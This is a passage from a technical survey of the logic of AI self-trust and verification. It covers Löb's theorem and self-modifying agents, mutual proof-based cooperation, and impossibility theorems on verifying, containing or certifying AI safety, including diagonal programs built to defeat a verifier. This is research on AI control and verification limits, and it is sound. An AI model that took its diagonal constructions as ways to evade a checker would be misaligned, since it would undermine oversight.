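One repair uses an infinite sequence of sound theories, each of which proves that the next is reliable about claims of one limited form, "for every number k, a certain calculation on k succeeds". Fallenstein and Soares give the example "up to time k, the AI does not destroy the world", and "the file survives" has the same form. They also show how to put comparisons of expected reward into this form, if the agent values later rewards less and everything involved is computable. An agent that uses these theories in turn can approve rewrites forever.

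The theories still get weaker along the sequence, in the sense that each proves the consistency of the next, which cannot prove its own. Unlike A₂, A₁ and A₀, however, the sequence never ends. The guarantee doesn't cover "the button eventually gets pressed", which asserts that there is some step at which this happens instead of ruling something out at every step.

*Parametric polymorphism*, one of the repairs that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff proposed, lets every generation keep the same theory. Add to Peano arithmetic a symbol κ for a natural number whose value the theory leaves open. Then add, for every formula φ(κ), the axiom

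$$\kappa > 0 \rightarrow \big(\Box\varphi(\kappa) \rightarrow \varphi(\kappa - 1)\big)$$

where □ means provability in this same enlarged theory, T_κ. The agent may trust its own theorems, but only after lowering κ by one.

These axioms are true whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, they hold trivially, because κ > 0 is false. Suppose they hold when κ is k. Then every theorem of T_κ is true when κ is k. When κ is k + 1, the axioms mean no more than that, so they still hold.

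Suppose agent A performs an action only if T_κ proves that the file will then survive the next κ steps. Agent B takes over one step later and uses the same rule, so if B acts, T_κ proves that the file survives κ steps from B's turn. From this, A can conclude that the file survives κ − 1 steps from B's turn. If A can also show that the file survives the handover, it has proved survival for κ steps from its own turn, as the rule requires. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. B can approve its own successor in the same way, and so on without end. An outsider who knows that T_κ is true for every value of κ can conclude that the file survives forever.

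This version also avoids the procrastination paradox. If the goal is that the button gets pressed within κ steps, the agent has to press now if κ is 0. T_κ can't rule out that κ is 0, so it can't prove that waiting works. But for the same reason, the agent can't leave the button to a successor whose behaviour it can't predict, even if a delay would be sensible. T_κ also proves its own consistency only under the assumption that κ > 0, which it can't prove. Likewise, if a descendant reports a theorem that doesn't mention κ, the agent can conclude only that the theorem is true if κ > 0.

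The post *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* says that parametric polymorphism and two related constructions avoid both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox. Researchers were still dissatisfied with these solutions, and the post suggests that they had not explained why clearly enough. One remaining concern is that, because of Löb's theorem, an agent still can't fully trust the output of its own reasoning when it encounters that output as a fact about the world.

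### Weaver's assertible sentences

Weaver addresses this concern with a system that affirms its own soundness in a weaker sense. He adds a predicate "is assertible", meaning roughly that a sentence has a perfect justification. The system's axioms let it infer "φ is assertible" from φ, but not the reverse. They also state that whatever follows from assertible sentences is assertible, and that the axioms themselves are assertible. The system can then prove, by working through any proof line by line, that every theorem is assertible. It also proves that its consistency is assertible. This doesn't contradict Gödel's theorem, because the system cannot prove that it is consistent.

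Weaver then changes the rule for acting so that if φ would permit an action, "φ is assertible" permits it as well. The machine M can now act when its assistant reports a proof, without checking the proof. The rule also covers the situation that Artemov's selector proofs create, in which M can prove that φ(n) is provable for every n but cannot prove "for every n, φ(n)". From the first statement the system can derive that the second is assertible, which is enough for M to act.

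This moves the assumption of trust from the theory to the rule for acting. Weaver proves that if the original theory is sound, the new system never proves a false sentence of arithmetic assertible. It isn't enough for the original theory to be consistent. If we start from Peano arithmetic plus the axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent", the new system is consistent but proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. Every other sentence is then assertible too, and M may do anything. Weaver also notes that his axioms remain consistent if we interpret "assertible" as true of every sentence. So the system's proof that all its theorems are assertible gives us no reason to trust them unless we already have reason to think the original theory is sound.

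The rule doesn't yet let M hand over control, because M would have to vouch for all its successor's future judgements at once. To allow this, Weaver adds unspecified numbers κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, each larger by one than the next. The first agent acts if it can prove that the goal is assertibly assertible, with "assertible" repeated κ₁ times, and its successor needs κ₂ repetitions. Trusting the successor adds one repetition, and κ₂ + 1 is κ₁, so the first agent can approve it. But natural numbers cannot decrease forever, so the κ's cannot all be ordinary natural numbers. Weaver admits that this solution is nonstandard and thinks the problem as currently posed is unlikely to have a standard one. He also suggests letting the second agent only prove theorems and leaving all actions to the first.

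Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) implemented another kind of repair by building a reflection principle into HOL4, a program that checks proofs in higher-order logic. The step from "φ is provable" to φ relies on a *model*, a mathematical structure in which everything provable is true. The logic alone cannot prove that a suitable model exists, since it would then prove its own consistency. To cover systems that replace themselves, Fallenstein and Kumar assume an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals, sets so big that the usual axioms of set theory do not imply that they exist. Someone who doubts the logic is unlikely to find these assumptions easier to believe.

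### Trust in degrees

In all these repairs, trust is all or nothing. An agent might instead think it very probable that its successor reasons well. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, according to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025). But probabilities don't automatically solve the problem. Fallenstein and Soares report that the self-describing probability assignment from the previous section leads to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as proof does.

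*Logical induction*, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, assigns mathematical sentences probabilities that it keeps revising. It works like a market in which a share in φ pays 1 if φ is true, and the price is the probability. Each day the algorithm sets prices so that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Demski and colleagues compare this with the older idea that a rational person should never accept a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. A reasoner with limited time cannot meet that standard in mathematics because it doesn't know all the consequences of its beliefs, so logical induction only requires that such bets be hard to find.

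The self-trust theorem for this algorithm states, roughly, that

$$P_{\text{today}}\big(\varphi \mid P_{\text{later}}(\varphi) > p\big) \gtrsim p$$

If the algorithm supposes that it will later give φ a probability above p, it gives φ a probability of at least about p today. Otherwise a trader could exploit the difference between today's price and the later one. The theorem requires a slightly blurred threshold rather than an exact one. In the previous section, a program defeated its probability device by reacting to an exact threshold.

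An agent could therefore trust its later beliefs without proving them true. But the theorem guarantees only that the error shrinks to zero over time. It gives no useful bound for any given day, and the early probabilities can be almost anything. The algorithm finds its prices by brute force and is far too slow to use. It also produces only beliefs, so the agent still needs a way to choose actions. Demski and colleagues report that logical induction does not support a suitable version of the decision theory they want to combine it with.

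Their own approach defines trust in terms of decisions. One agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. A design tiles if an agent with that design trusts its later selves. They study *updateless decision theory*, in which an agent takes the action that it would have wanted to commit to before making its observations. In one version, the agent chooses a complete plan for all possible observations at once. If the agent's reward depends only on its outward behaviour, a plan that involves self-modification does no better than a plan with the same outward behaviour and no self-modification, so the agent has no reason to prefer it. They find this unsatisfying, because the agent makes only a single decision and never has to trust a later self.

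The other version chooses one action at a time, and the agent can then fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to choose between a red and a green button twice, without remembering the first choice. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it expects its other choice to be red, it chooses red, and would do better to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues assume that such situations do not arise, and that each self-modification fixes only one later action. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

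1. Modifying itself is worth as much to the agent as pretending to do so and later taking the action that the modification would have forced.
2. That is worth no more than the best possible pair of a present and a later action.
3. The agent expects its own later choice to be worth at least as much as the later action in that best pair.
4. So it gains nothing by forcing the later action now.

The argument depends mostly on step 3, which Demski and colleagues concede is like knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. This assumption nearly breaks the Vingean principle, since the agent need not know its later action but must estimate its value as well as if it did. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes the assumption so that this estimate may fall short by up to ε. The agent might then prefer to modify itself, but it would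 expect to gain at most ε by doing so.

Even a perfect tiling theorem would show only that an agent has no incentive to change its goal. An agent whose goal is to delete the protected file can meet the same assumptions and would keep that goal just as reliably.

### Two programs that verify each other

Löb's theorem can also help programs trust each other. In a 2014 paper on the prisoner's dilemma, Mihály Bárász and colleagues studied programs that read each other's code before deciding whether to cooperate. Suppose programs A and B run on separate computers, and each can store a backup of the other's protected file. Storing a backup takes space, so each would do best to have its own file backed up without storing the other's. If each tried to predict the other by running its code, neither would ever finish.

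Let each program instead search for a proof in T that the other one stores the backup, and store the other's file as soon as it finds one. Let a be the sentence "A stores B's file" and b the sentence "B stores A's file". T proves a ↔ □b and b ↔ □a, because that is how the programs work. Then:

1. Suppose □(a ∧ b). It follows that □a and □b.
2. From □b we get a, and from □a we get b.
3. So T proves □(a ∧ b) → (a ∧ b).
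4. By Löb's theorem, T proves a ∧ b.

So there is a proof that both programs store the backups, and each program eventually finds one and stores the other's file. The programs need not be similar, as long as each acts on such proofs. Nobody can exploit them either. If T is sound and B never stores anything, A finds no proof that B stores A's file, so A doesn't store B's.

The reflection principle in line 3 is the kind of statement that A could not prove about its successor. Here T can prove it, because the programs act on the proof and so make its conclusion true. A proof that some action is safe does not make the action safe. The same reasoning can lead to bad outcomes. Suppose each program deletes its file if it finds a proof that the other deletes its own. Löb's theorem then shows that both files are lost. The programs predict each other correctly in either case, but whether the outcome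 is good depends on the rules they were given.

In this form the search may take arbitrarily long. Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs that search only for proofs up to a certain length. Writing down a length limit k takes only about log k symbols, so a proof about a search with limit k can be much shorter than k. If the limit is high enough, a proof that both programs cooperate fits within it, and both programs find that proof. The theorem therefore applies to programs that always finish, although the limit may need to be large.

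### Agents that do not act on proofs

AI systems that learn from data don't choose their actions by searching for proofs, so the Löbian obstacle would not stop a neural network from writing a successor and starting it without proving anything. In the abstract it published with *Vingean Reflection*, MIRI concedes that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but defends the work because proof appears to be the best available formal model of abstract reasoning about successors.

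Fallenstein and Soares expect self-improving systems to use formal logic when they need very high confidence in some property of a successor's code. This matters partly because errors accumulate. If each rewrite independently has a one-in-a-million chance of removing a safeguard, the chance that at least one of a million rewrites does so is about 63%. But a trained network's behaviour depends on a huge number of learned parameters, not on code that makes the network's purpose explicit, so a proof about its code may be infeasible even where Löb's theorem would permit one.

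They also expect similar problems to appear without formal proofs. The procrastination paradox supports this, since it requires only that the agent have enough trust in its own later reasoning, whether or not that reasoning uses proofs. It is less clear that the Löbian obstacle carries over, because a system that reasons in probabilities can act without being certain. Christiano and colleagues think that a heuristic estimator could be sound while remaining unsure of its own soundness, which would avoid most plausible paradoxes. Such a system might approve a successor based on tests, as developers do now. If the successor has no part in judging the tests, their result does not depend on whether its reasoning is sound. But tests cover only the situations that someone thought to try, and in other situations the system would have to rely on the successor's judgement.

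## Impossibility theorems stated for AI systems

A number of papers apply the theorems of Gödel, Turing and Rice directly to AI systems and conclude that nobody can contain a superintelligence, verify that an AI is aligned, or certify that it will stay safe as it changes. In their survey, Brcic and Yampolskiy list uncontainability and unverifiability among the proven results. They also found that some of the theorems they collected are too specific or rest on implicit assumptions that limit their application. How widely each theorem applies depends on its definitions, and several of these papers state conclusions that are broader than their proofs support.

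### Alignment and systems that always halt

In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues considered whether an algorithm could determine if an AI system will harm humans and if people can contain it. They showed by a reduction from the halting problem that no algorithm can do this for every system, according to *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024). The earlier program that runs q in a sealed copy of the computer and then deletes the file shows how such a reduction works if any harmful act replaces the deletion. Such a result rules out a procedure that predicts what every program will do, but not precautions that need no prediction, such as keeping every program off the network.

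Melo and colleagues prove a similar theorem about alignment. They assume we are given a judge, a program that takes an input and an output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. A model is aligned if the judge accepts its output for every input. Rice's theorem then implies that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary model is aligned.

They conclude that developers should build alignment into a system's architecture instead of testing for it afterwards. Developers would start from a finite set of models and operations that they have proved safe, and combine them only in ways that preserve safety. This yields an infinite list of aligned systems. A verifier that accepts only systems on the list is sound but not complete, because no algorithm can list all the aligned ones.

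One such construction runs the judge on every output and replaces any output it rejects with a harmless default. The combined system is aligned for any model that always produces an output. It runs more slowly than the model alone, and the default answers may be less useful, but the main difficulty is writing the judge.

Melo and colleagues also want systems that always halt, because the judge cannot assess an output that never arrives. A feed-forward neural network does a fixed amount of computation for each input, but a program that calls the network in a loop may never stop unless a counter limits its steps. They claim that once halting is decidable for a class of systems, alignment is decidable too. This is true if the length of inputs is bounded, since one can then try every input, but it is not true in general. Consider a program that reads a number n, runs q in a sealed copy for n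 steps, deletes the protected file if q has stopped by then, and halts. This program halts on every input, but it is safe on every input only if q runs forever, which no algorithm can decide for every q. A fixed limit on the number of steps, which a counter can enforce, does make alignment decidable, because the system can then read only a limited part of its input, which leaves finitely many cases to check.

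Melo and colleagues add that the number of cases has to be manageable, on the order of 2^80 rather than the 2^1,000,000 possible states of a one-megabit memory. They also note that a system that halts can still be misaligned, even though halting makes alignment decidable.

### Accurate, trusted and human-level systems

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, compare what an AI system can solve with what people can prove. They define three properties:

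- A system is *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer. It may answer "don't know".
- A group of people *trusts* a system if they assume that it is accurate. They may base this on proofs, tests or both, and they may be mistaken.
- A system has *human-level reasoning* if it can solve every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution. A randomized system only needs some positive probability of solving it.

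They prove that no system has all three. Their main example is recognising *well-behaved* programs, which stop on every input. Let A be the AI system, and suppose for now that A always finishes and makes no random choices. The *Gödel program* for A is the diagonal program with an endless loop in place of the deletion. It loops forever if A answers "well-behaved", and otherwise stops. As with the protected file, an accurate A cannot approve this program, but people who trust A can conclude that the program is well-behaved.

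In the full proof, A may run forever or make random choices. The Gödel program, which we call G, therefore does not run A but reads a *trace*, a finite record of a run of A:

1. G takes as input a program P and a text T.
2. G checks whether T is a valid trace of A judging P and ends in the verdict "well-behaved". If not, G stops.
3. Otherwise, G runs P on the input (P, T) and returns "Not" followed by the result.

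If A is accurate, G always stops, because checking a trace takes finite time and step 3 runs only programs that A has correctly called well-behaved. Suppose some trace T ends with A calling G well-behaved. On the input (G, T), G would run itself on the same input again and never stop, so A's verdict would be false. An accurate A therefore has no such trace. If A gave this verdict with any positive probability, a trace of it would exist, so the proof also covers randomized systems.

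Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to other tasks. For any semantic property that some programs have and others lack, including "never enters a harmful state", they use a program that consults A and then does the opposite of A's answer. This version assumes that A always finishes and does no harm while it runs. For planning, they treat a program's configurations as positions in a puzzle and halting as the goal. An accurate A then fails to identify some unsolvable puzzle as unsolvable, even though people who trust A have a short proof that it is. They also prove a version with time limits.

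### What people add to the proof

The proof shows that if A is accurate, G is well-behaved. A system that can reason about programs could prove this conditional, just as people can. People who trust A then add the premise that A is accurate, which A itself does not have. If they trust A because of tests, their conclusion about G is only as reliable as the tests. If A is inaccurate, G may run forever on some input, and their supposedly provable solution is wrong.

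Let B be a second system that reasons as people do and takes the same premise, the accuracy of A, as an axiom. B can solve G, and people who trust only A have no advantage over B. In reply to a similar suggestion, Panigrahy and Sharan point out that any extended system has a Gödel program of its own, as the patched verifier V′ did. But to solve B's Gödel program, people would have to assume that B is accurate, and therefore that their own methods of reasoning are sound.

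People can have Gödel programs too. Suppose a program reproduces a particular mathematician's verdicts. A Gödel program for her can then loop forever if she calls it well-behaved, and stop otherwise. If she is accurate, she cannot call it well-behaved, but an AI system that trusts her can. By the paper's standard, she then fails to match the AI system, just as the system fails to match people who trust it. The theorem shows that no accurate reasoner can solve everything that others can solve by trusting it, which does not make people superior to machines.

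A stronger conclusion follows if trust has to rest on proof. If people could prove that A is accurate, they could also prove that G is well-behaved. If A had human-level reasoning, it would then have to call G well-behaved with positive probability, and so it would not be accurate. Therefore, if a system is accurate and can solve everything people can prove, people cannot prove that it is accurate. This resembles the second incompleteness theorem, with the AI system in place of the formal theory. The result matters to anyone who hopes to prove a very capable reasoner reliable before using it. But people can still prove the accuracy of a system that abstains on some problems they can solve, and nobody may need the system to solve those problems.

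Panigrahy and Sharan concede that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They think the limit is worth knowing because of the money now going into reliable human-level AI. More speculatively, they suggest that programs which call the system judging them may not be implausible once AI systems are general-purpose. Such a program creates a contradiction only if it also acts against the verdict. To the objection that human reasoning is also error-prone, they reply that they claim only that people can solve some problems that an accurate, trusted system can't, not that human reasoning is strictly superior.

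### The Penrose–Lucas argument

The philosopher John Lucas in 1961 and the physicist Roger Penrose in 1989 argued from Gödel's theorem that people have mathematical insights that no machine can have. They reasoned that a machine that proves theorems cannot prove its own Gödel sentence, but people can see that the sentence is true.

The argument is highly contested. A core objection, which Panigrahy and Sharan trace to Turing in 1950, is that people cannot be certain their own reasoning is sound either. To see that a theory's Gödel sentence is true, one has to know that the theory is consistent. The theory itself can prove that if it is consistent, the sentence is true. If a machine reproduced a mathematician's reasoning, she would have to know that her own reasoning is consistent to see that the machine's Gödel sentence is true. By the second incompleteness theorem, she could not prove this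 consistency with that reasoning alone.

Panigrahy and Sharan say that their goal differs from that of Lucas and Penrose because they compare human reasoning only with systems that are both accurate and trusted. They thus make explicit a premise that Lucas and Penrose took for granted, which closes the gap in the older argument. But the term "human-level reasoning" can still suggest Lucas and Penrose's conclusion, since it describes an ability that a human would also lack when judging a program built around her own verdicts.

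### Systems that answer with probabilities

Panigrahy and Sharan also replace accuracy with a form of *calibration*. If A is calibrated and answers "halts" with probability p > 0 when asked about a program, the program must halt with probability between p − 0.25 and p + 0.25. The same condition applies to the answer "does not halt".

A program that asks A once and loops if the answer is "halts" does not defeat such a system. If A always finishes, the program halts with probability 1 − p, so A can answer "halts" half the time and be calibrated. A program can defeat A only if a small change in p greatly changes the program's behavior. Panigrahy and Sharan's program therefore runs A repeatedly on the program's own text and compares how often A answers "halts" with how often a fair coin lands heads. It decides which is more frequent using a statistical procedure with an error rate of at most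 1%. The program loops forever if the procedure picks the "halts" answers and stops otherwise.

| p, the probability that A answers "halts" | Probability that the program halts | What calibration requires |
|---|---|---|
| above 0.5 | at most 0.01 | more than 0.25 |
| exactly 0.5 | at most 0.1 | at least 0.25 |
| above 0 and below 0.5 | at least 0.99 | less than 0.75 |

All three cases violate calibration, so p must be 0. A then never answers "halts", although the program halts with probability at least 0.99. The proof does not quite establish the theorem's claim that A always abstains, because the definition still allows A to answer "does not halt" up to about a quarter of the time.

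Panigrahy and Sharan's definition of calibration is stricter than the usual one because it has to hold for every program. In the usual sense, a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she forecasts a 70% chance, and one bad forecast hardly matters. A system can be calibrated in that sense and still be badly wrong about this program.

### Generality within a budget

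In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) claims that no agent can certify its own general intelligence. Majumdar defines AGI relative to a family of tasks, a probability distribution over them, a way of scoring performance, and limits on computation, memory, training examples, time and tool use. An AGI must satisfy nine axioms. The breadth axiom, for example, requires it to reach a certain score on a randomly chosen task with high probability. Others cover robustness, calibration and obeying constraints.

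Majumdar uses Rice's theorem to conclude that no algorithm can decide whether an agent is an AGI in this sense, since this depends only on the agent's behaviour and some agents are AGIs while others are not. But Rice's theorem concerns all programs, and Majumdar's agents are only those that stay within the budget. The theorem's proof uses a program that runs an arbitrary program q before doing anything else. If q runs long enough, this program exceeds any fixed time limit, so it is not one of Majumdar's agents and the proof does not carry over to them.

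With finitely many tasks and a time limit, an evaluator can decide whether an agent meets the required success rate by running it on each task and computing the scores. With infinitely many tasks, the evaluator can use a finite set with 99.9% of the probability and estimate the success rate to within 0.1 percentage points. Only agents within that margin of the required rate remain in doubt.

A weaker result does hold. Majumdar also proposes limiting the certifier to the same kind of budget as the agent. If an agent can run the certifier and still have enough budget left for the tasks, it can run the certifier on the agent's own text, fail the tasks if the certifier approves, and perform them well otherwise, which makes the certifier wrong about this agent. But an evaluator with a larger budget can run the agent and see how it performs.

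Even if the theorem were correct, it would not rule out self-certification, because the proof concerns a procedure that is right about all agents, and an agent that certifies itself only has to be right about itself. Nor would the theorem support Majumdar's conclusion that recursive self-improvement schemes are ill-posed if they rely on self-certification, since a self-improving agent needs a sound test for its successors but not a complete one.

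Majumdar also argues, in the style of Tarski, that no sound theory has a formula that it proves for exactly the agents that are AGIs. Majumdar reasons that with such a formula, one could decide whether an agent is an AGI by searching for a proof of the formula or of its negation. But when an agent is not an AGI, the theory might prove neither, and the search would never end. For example, if Peano arithmetic is sound, it proves "p deletes the file at some point" for exactly the programs that do, even though no algorithm decides this property.

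### Safety on every finite machine

Gumbau Mezquita argues, against Melo and colleagues, that restricting AI to finite machines that halt does not make safety decidable in general. The argument uses a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950, which states that no algorithm can list exactly the first-order sentences that are true in every finite structure. A *finite structure* is a finite set of objects with relations among them, such as the memory cells of a computer and the moments of its run.

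The proof constructs, for each Turing machine M, a sentence that describes a run of M from start to halt on a finite grid of moments and memory cells. Some finite structure satisfies this sentence exactly when M halts, so the sentence's negation is true in every finite structure exactly when M runs forever. An algorithm that listed all the negations true in every finite structure would therefore also list all the machines that run forever, which is impossible.

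Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can certify a safety property across all possible finite hardware configurations, but grants that exhaustive search can settle the question for any one of them. A particular computer is one such configuration. Exhaustive search can also cover every configuration up to a maximum size, because there are finitely many. The question becomes undecidable only if the size has no upper limit.

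Gumbau Mezquita replies that a guarantee has to cover whatever configuration the system's self-modification produces next. This is a good reason to want a guarantee for more than one configuration, but a system with a fixed limit on its memory can reach only finitely many configurations. Even without that limit, the theorem rules out only a procedure that works for all safety claims. The earlier scan for file commands, for instance, is sound on hardware of any size.

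### Safety after self-modification

Gumbau Mezquita's second theorem concerns systems that rewrite themselves. A *transition operator* Φ is an algorithm that turns the text of any program x into the text of its successor Φ(x). Let S be a safety property. According to the theorem, no algorithm can determine for every x whether x and Φ(x) agree about S, meaning that both have it or both lack it. The theorem assumes that:

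- programs that behave alike have successors that behave alike;
- Φ turns some program that has S into one that lacks it;
- a program that never returns any output lacks S, and so does its successor.

Under the first assumption, whether x and Φ(x) agree about S depends only on what x does, so it is a semantic property of x. The other two assumptions ensure that some programs have this property and others lack it. The theorem then follows from Rice's theorem.

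The third assumption excludes the case of the protected file, because a program that does nothing never deletes it. This is easy to fix, since the proof only needs some program that agrees with its successor. The second assumption matters more. A system can keep its old code unless it finds, within a fixed time, a proof in a sound theory that the new version never deletes the file. Such a system never turns a safe program into an unsafe one, so the theorem does not apply to it.

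This system may not meet the first assumption either, because whether it finds a proof in time can depend on how its code is written. Neural networks need not meet it, because two networks with different parameters can behave identically and then behave differently after further training.

A system that changes only when it has a proof that the change is safe will reject safe changes that it cannot prove safe. As the previous section showed, these can include a successor that judges by the same kind of proof. Gumbau Mezquita treats such systems as a case of *proof-carrying code*, in which a program comes with a proof of its safety, and thinks this approach removes the period in which a new version runs unverified, but not the undecidability. Yet Gumbau Mezquita also writes that restricting Φ to a small, fixed set of permitted changes can take a system outside the theorem, and requiring proofs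 can do so for the same reason.

Gumbau Mezquita draws a "Safety-Generality Dichotomy" from the theorem, but neither of its two claims follows. The first is that no algorithm can determine whether the successor of a program known to be safe will also be safe. The second is that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have its safety certified for the future. In the paper's own example, S is the property of returning an output for every input, and each successor returns an output only for the input 0. No successor has S, so the answer to whether a successor is safe is always no. In this example, no algorithm can decide whether the present program has S.

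The second claim also has a counterexample. In it, a program is safe if it answers every input with a number and does not answer 7 to the input 0. Each successor adds 1 to all of its predecessor's answers. These definitions meet the theorem's assumptions, because a program that always answers 6 is safe and its successor is not. If the first program always answers 8, its successors answer 9, 10, 11 and so on. The behaviour never stops changing, but simple arithmetic shows that every version is safe.

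### Complexity and uniform certification

The *Kolmogorov complexity* K(x) of a text x is the length of the shortest program that prints it. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* treats a single interaction (an input, an output and a policy) as a text x. P(x) is the claim that the output complies with the policy. The paper proves that for any sound theory T and any large enough n, T proves no sentence of the form "P(x) and K(x) > n".

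Suppose T proved such a sentence. A program could then search the proofs of T for the first such sentence and print its x. The program consists of a fixed amount of text plus a specification of n, which takes about log n symbols. For large n, the program is shorter than n symbols, so K(x) is less than n and T has proved a false sentence. Gregory Chaitin used this argument in 1974 for the claim K(x) > n alone.

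The paper then infers that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant interactions above a certain complexity. This does not follow, because P(x) may be easy to prove even when T cannot prove that x is complex. Suppose the policy forbids any output that contains a deletion command. A verifier can check this by reading the output, even if the input consists of a million random-looking sensor readings. Similarly, a calculation from the recorded speeds and distances might settle whether an interaction complies with a minimum stopping distance, which is one of the paper's examples.

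*Limits of Uniform Certification in the Standard Turing Model* (Buono, 2026) applies Rice's theorem to the question of whether P = NP. SAT is the problem of determining whether a logical formula can be made true. A program that solved every case of SAT in polynomial time would lead to polynomial-time programs for every problem in a large class called NP, so P would equal NP. Buono argues that proving that a program does this would affect the whole class and so create an "implicit decider", which Rice's theorem forbids. Buono contrasts this with a proof about the sorting method quicksort, which would remain "local".

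Buono is right that no single test can correctly identify all the programs that solve SAT in polynomial time, but someone could still prove that a particular program does. That proof would have consequences for many problems, but it would not tell us whether any other program solves SAT in polynomial time.

| Result | What it is meant to exclude | Main step of the proof | What may fail for a real system |
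|---|---|---|---|
| Alfonseca and colleagues, on harm and containment | a procedure that predicts harm for every program | reduction from the halting problem | users may not need to judge arbitrary programs |
| Melo and colleagues, on alignment | a procedure that recognises every aligned model | Rice's theorem | developers can choose how to build the model |
| Panigrahy and Sharan, on accuracy | an accurate, trusted system that solves everything people can prove | a program that acts against A's verdict | people assume that A is accurate, while A may not use that premise |
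| Panigrahy and Sharan, on calibration | a calibrated system that recognises every program that almost certainly halts | a program that samples A's answers and reacts to a threshold | calibration has to hold for every single program |
| Majumdar, on self-certified AGI | a procedure that recognises every AGI | Rice's theorem | agents have a time limit, so the proof fails |
| Gumbau Mezquita, on finite hardware | a procedure for all safety claims about all finite machines | a sentence that describes a halting run | hardware has a maximum size |
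| Gumbau Mezquita, on self-modification | a procedure that determines whether any program and its successor agree about safety | Rice's theorem, applied to this agreement | the system may change only on proof |
| *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* | a verifier that certifies all complex compliant interactions | a short program that prints a supposedly complex text | users need proof of compliance, not of complexity |
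| Buono, on uniform certification | a proof that one program solves SAT in polynomial time | an "implicit decider" | a proof about one program does not judge the others |

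## Finite systems, limited time and neural networks

Most of the theorems so far concern programs with unlimited time and memory, but real computers have limited amounts of both. As the previous section noted, a verifier can be total, sound and complete under a fixed limit by trying every case. The obstacle is then the time and memory this takes, and a version of the diagonal argument applies to those requirements too.

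### Trying every state

Suppose a computer has no inputs and 300 bits of memory, which hold its program, its data and its position in the program. The memory has 2^300 possible states, or about 2 × 10^90, so within 2^300 steps the computer must either stop or return to an earlier state. If it returns to an earlier state, it repeats the same cycle forever, because each state determines the next. A verifier can therefore simulate 2^300 steps and accept if the protected file is still there. This verifier always finishes and is right about every program that fits in the memory.

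Simulating a program with 300 bits of memory could take 2 × 10^72 seconds at a billion billion steps per second, while the universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. Those 300 bits hold only 37 characters of ordinary text, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible states. Simulation is also a poor way to judge many programs that are easy to understand. If a program counts to 2^250 and then deletes the file, the simulation needs more than 10^75 steps to reach the deletion, but anyone who reads the program can see that it will delete the file.

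This verifier needs 300 bits for the simulated computer and about 300 more to count the steps, so it does not fit on the computer whose programs it checks. Its diagonal program has to run the verifier, so that does not fit either. Any perfect verifier for that computer's programs must be too large to leave room for its own diagonal program, because it would be wrong about that program if the program fit.

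### The diagonal program with a deadline

Time limits have a similar effect. Panigrahy and Sharan prove this for the question of whether a program halts within T steps, and their argument works equally well for the protected file. Let V be a verifier that can answer "yes", "no" or "don't know", and let D_T be this program:

```
program D_T:
    ask V: "does D_T delete the file within T steps?"
    if V answers "no":
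        delete the protected file
    otherwise:
        loop forever
```

Apart from running V, D_T takes only a small fixed number of steps, c. Suppose V never gives a wrong answer.

1. V cannot answer "yes", because D_T would then loop forever and never delete the file.
2. If V answers "no" after fewer than T − c steps, D_T deletes the file before the deadline, so the answer is wrong.
3. A V that finishes in fewer than T − c steps must therefore answer "don't know".

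The correct answer is "no", and the proof is only a few lines long however large T is. It relies on the premise that V is accurate, as does the earlier result about accurate and trusted systems.

A slower verifier can answer correctly. Suppose T is a trillion, and V simulates a program for T steps and then reports whether it has deleted the file. When V simulates D_T, the simulated D_T is still running its own copy of V at step T, so V correctly answers "no". The real D_T deletes the file shortly after step T, but V's guarantee covers only the first T steps.

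Writing the number one trillion takes only 40 binary digits, and each further digit doubles the time that V may need. An accurate verifier that always answers must therefore take time that grows exponentially with the length of the question, at least for some questions. This result does not depend on any unproved conjecture such as P ≠ NP. V may still answer quickly about programs that do not consult it.

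Panigrahy and Sharan derive a similar result about finding a route through a graph, a set of points joined by arrows. A short program can describe a huge graph by listing the arrows that leave any given point. As in their planning result, the points can be a program's states and the goal can be halting. For some graphs with T points, an accurate system needs nearly T steps to answer, even though there is a short proof that no route exists.

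### What people verify about neural networks

A feed-forward neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the values from the layer before, and then usually applies a simple function to it. The most common such function is the *rectified linear unit*, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The usual claim to verify is that for every input in a region X, the output of the network f lies in a set Y:

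$$\forall x \in X:\ f(x) \in Y$$

For an image classifier, X might contain every image that differs from a given photograph by at most a small amount ε in each pixel, and Y the outputs that give the correct label. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) also describes ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft when to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs describing the aircraft's situation, five outputs for the possible advisories, and 300 ReLU neurons.

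These claims are decidable. Each ReLU either passes its value on or outputs zero, so 300 ReLUs have at most 2^300 on-off patterns, the same as the number of states of 300 bits. Within each pattern, the network only adds and multiplies by constants. If linear inequalities define X and Y, linear programming, a standard method, can quickly determine whether an input with that pattern violates the claim. A verifier that checks every pattern this way is total, sound and complete.

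Every known verification method takes exponential time on some networks. As Agarwal recounts, Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a linear specification is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because anyone can check a violating input by running the network. It is among the hardest problems in NP because networks can encode the logical formulas of SAT.

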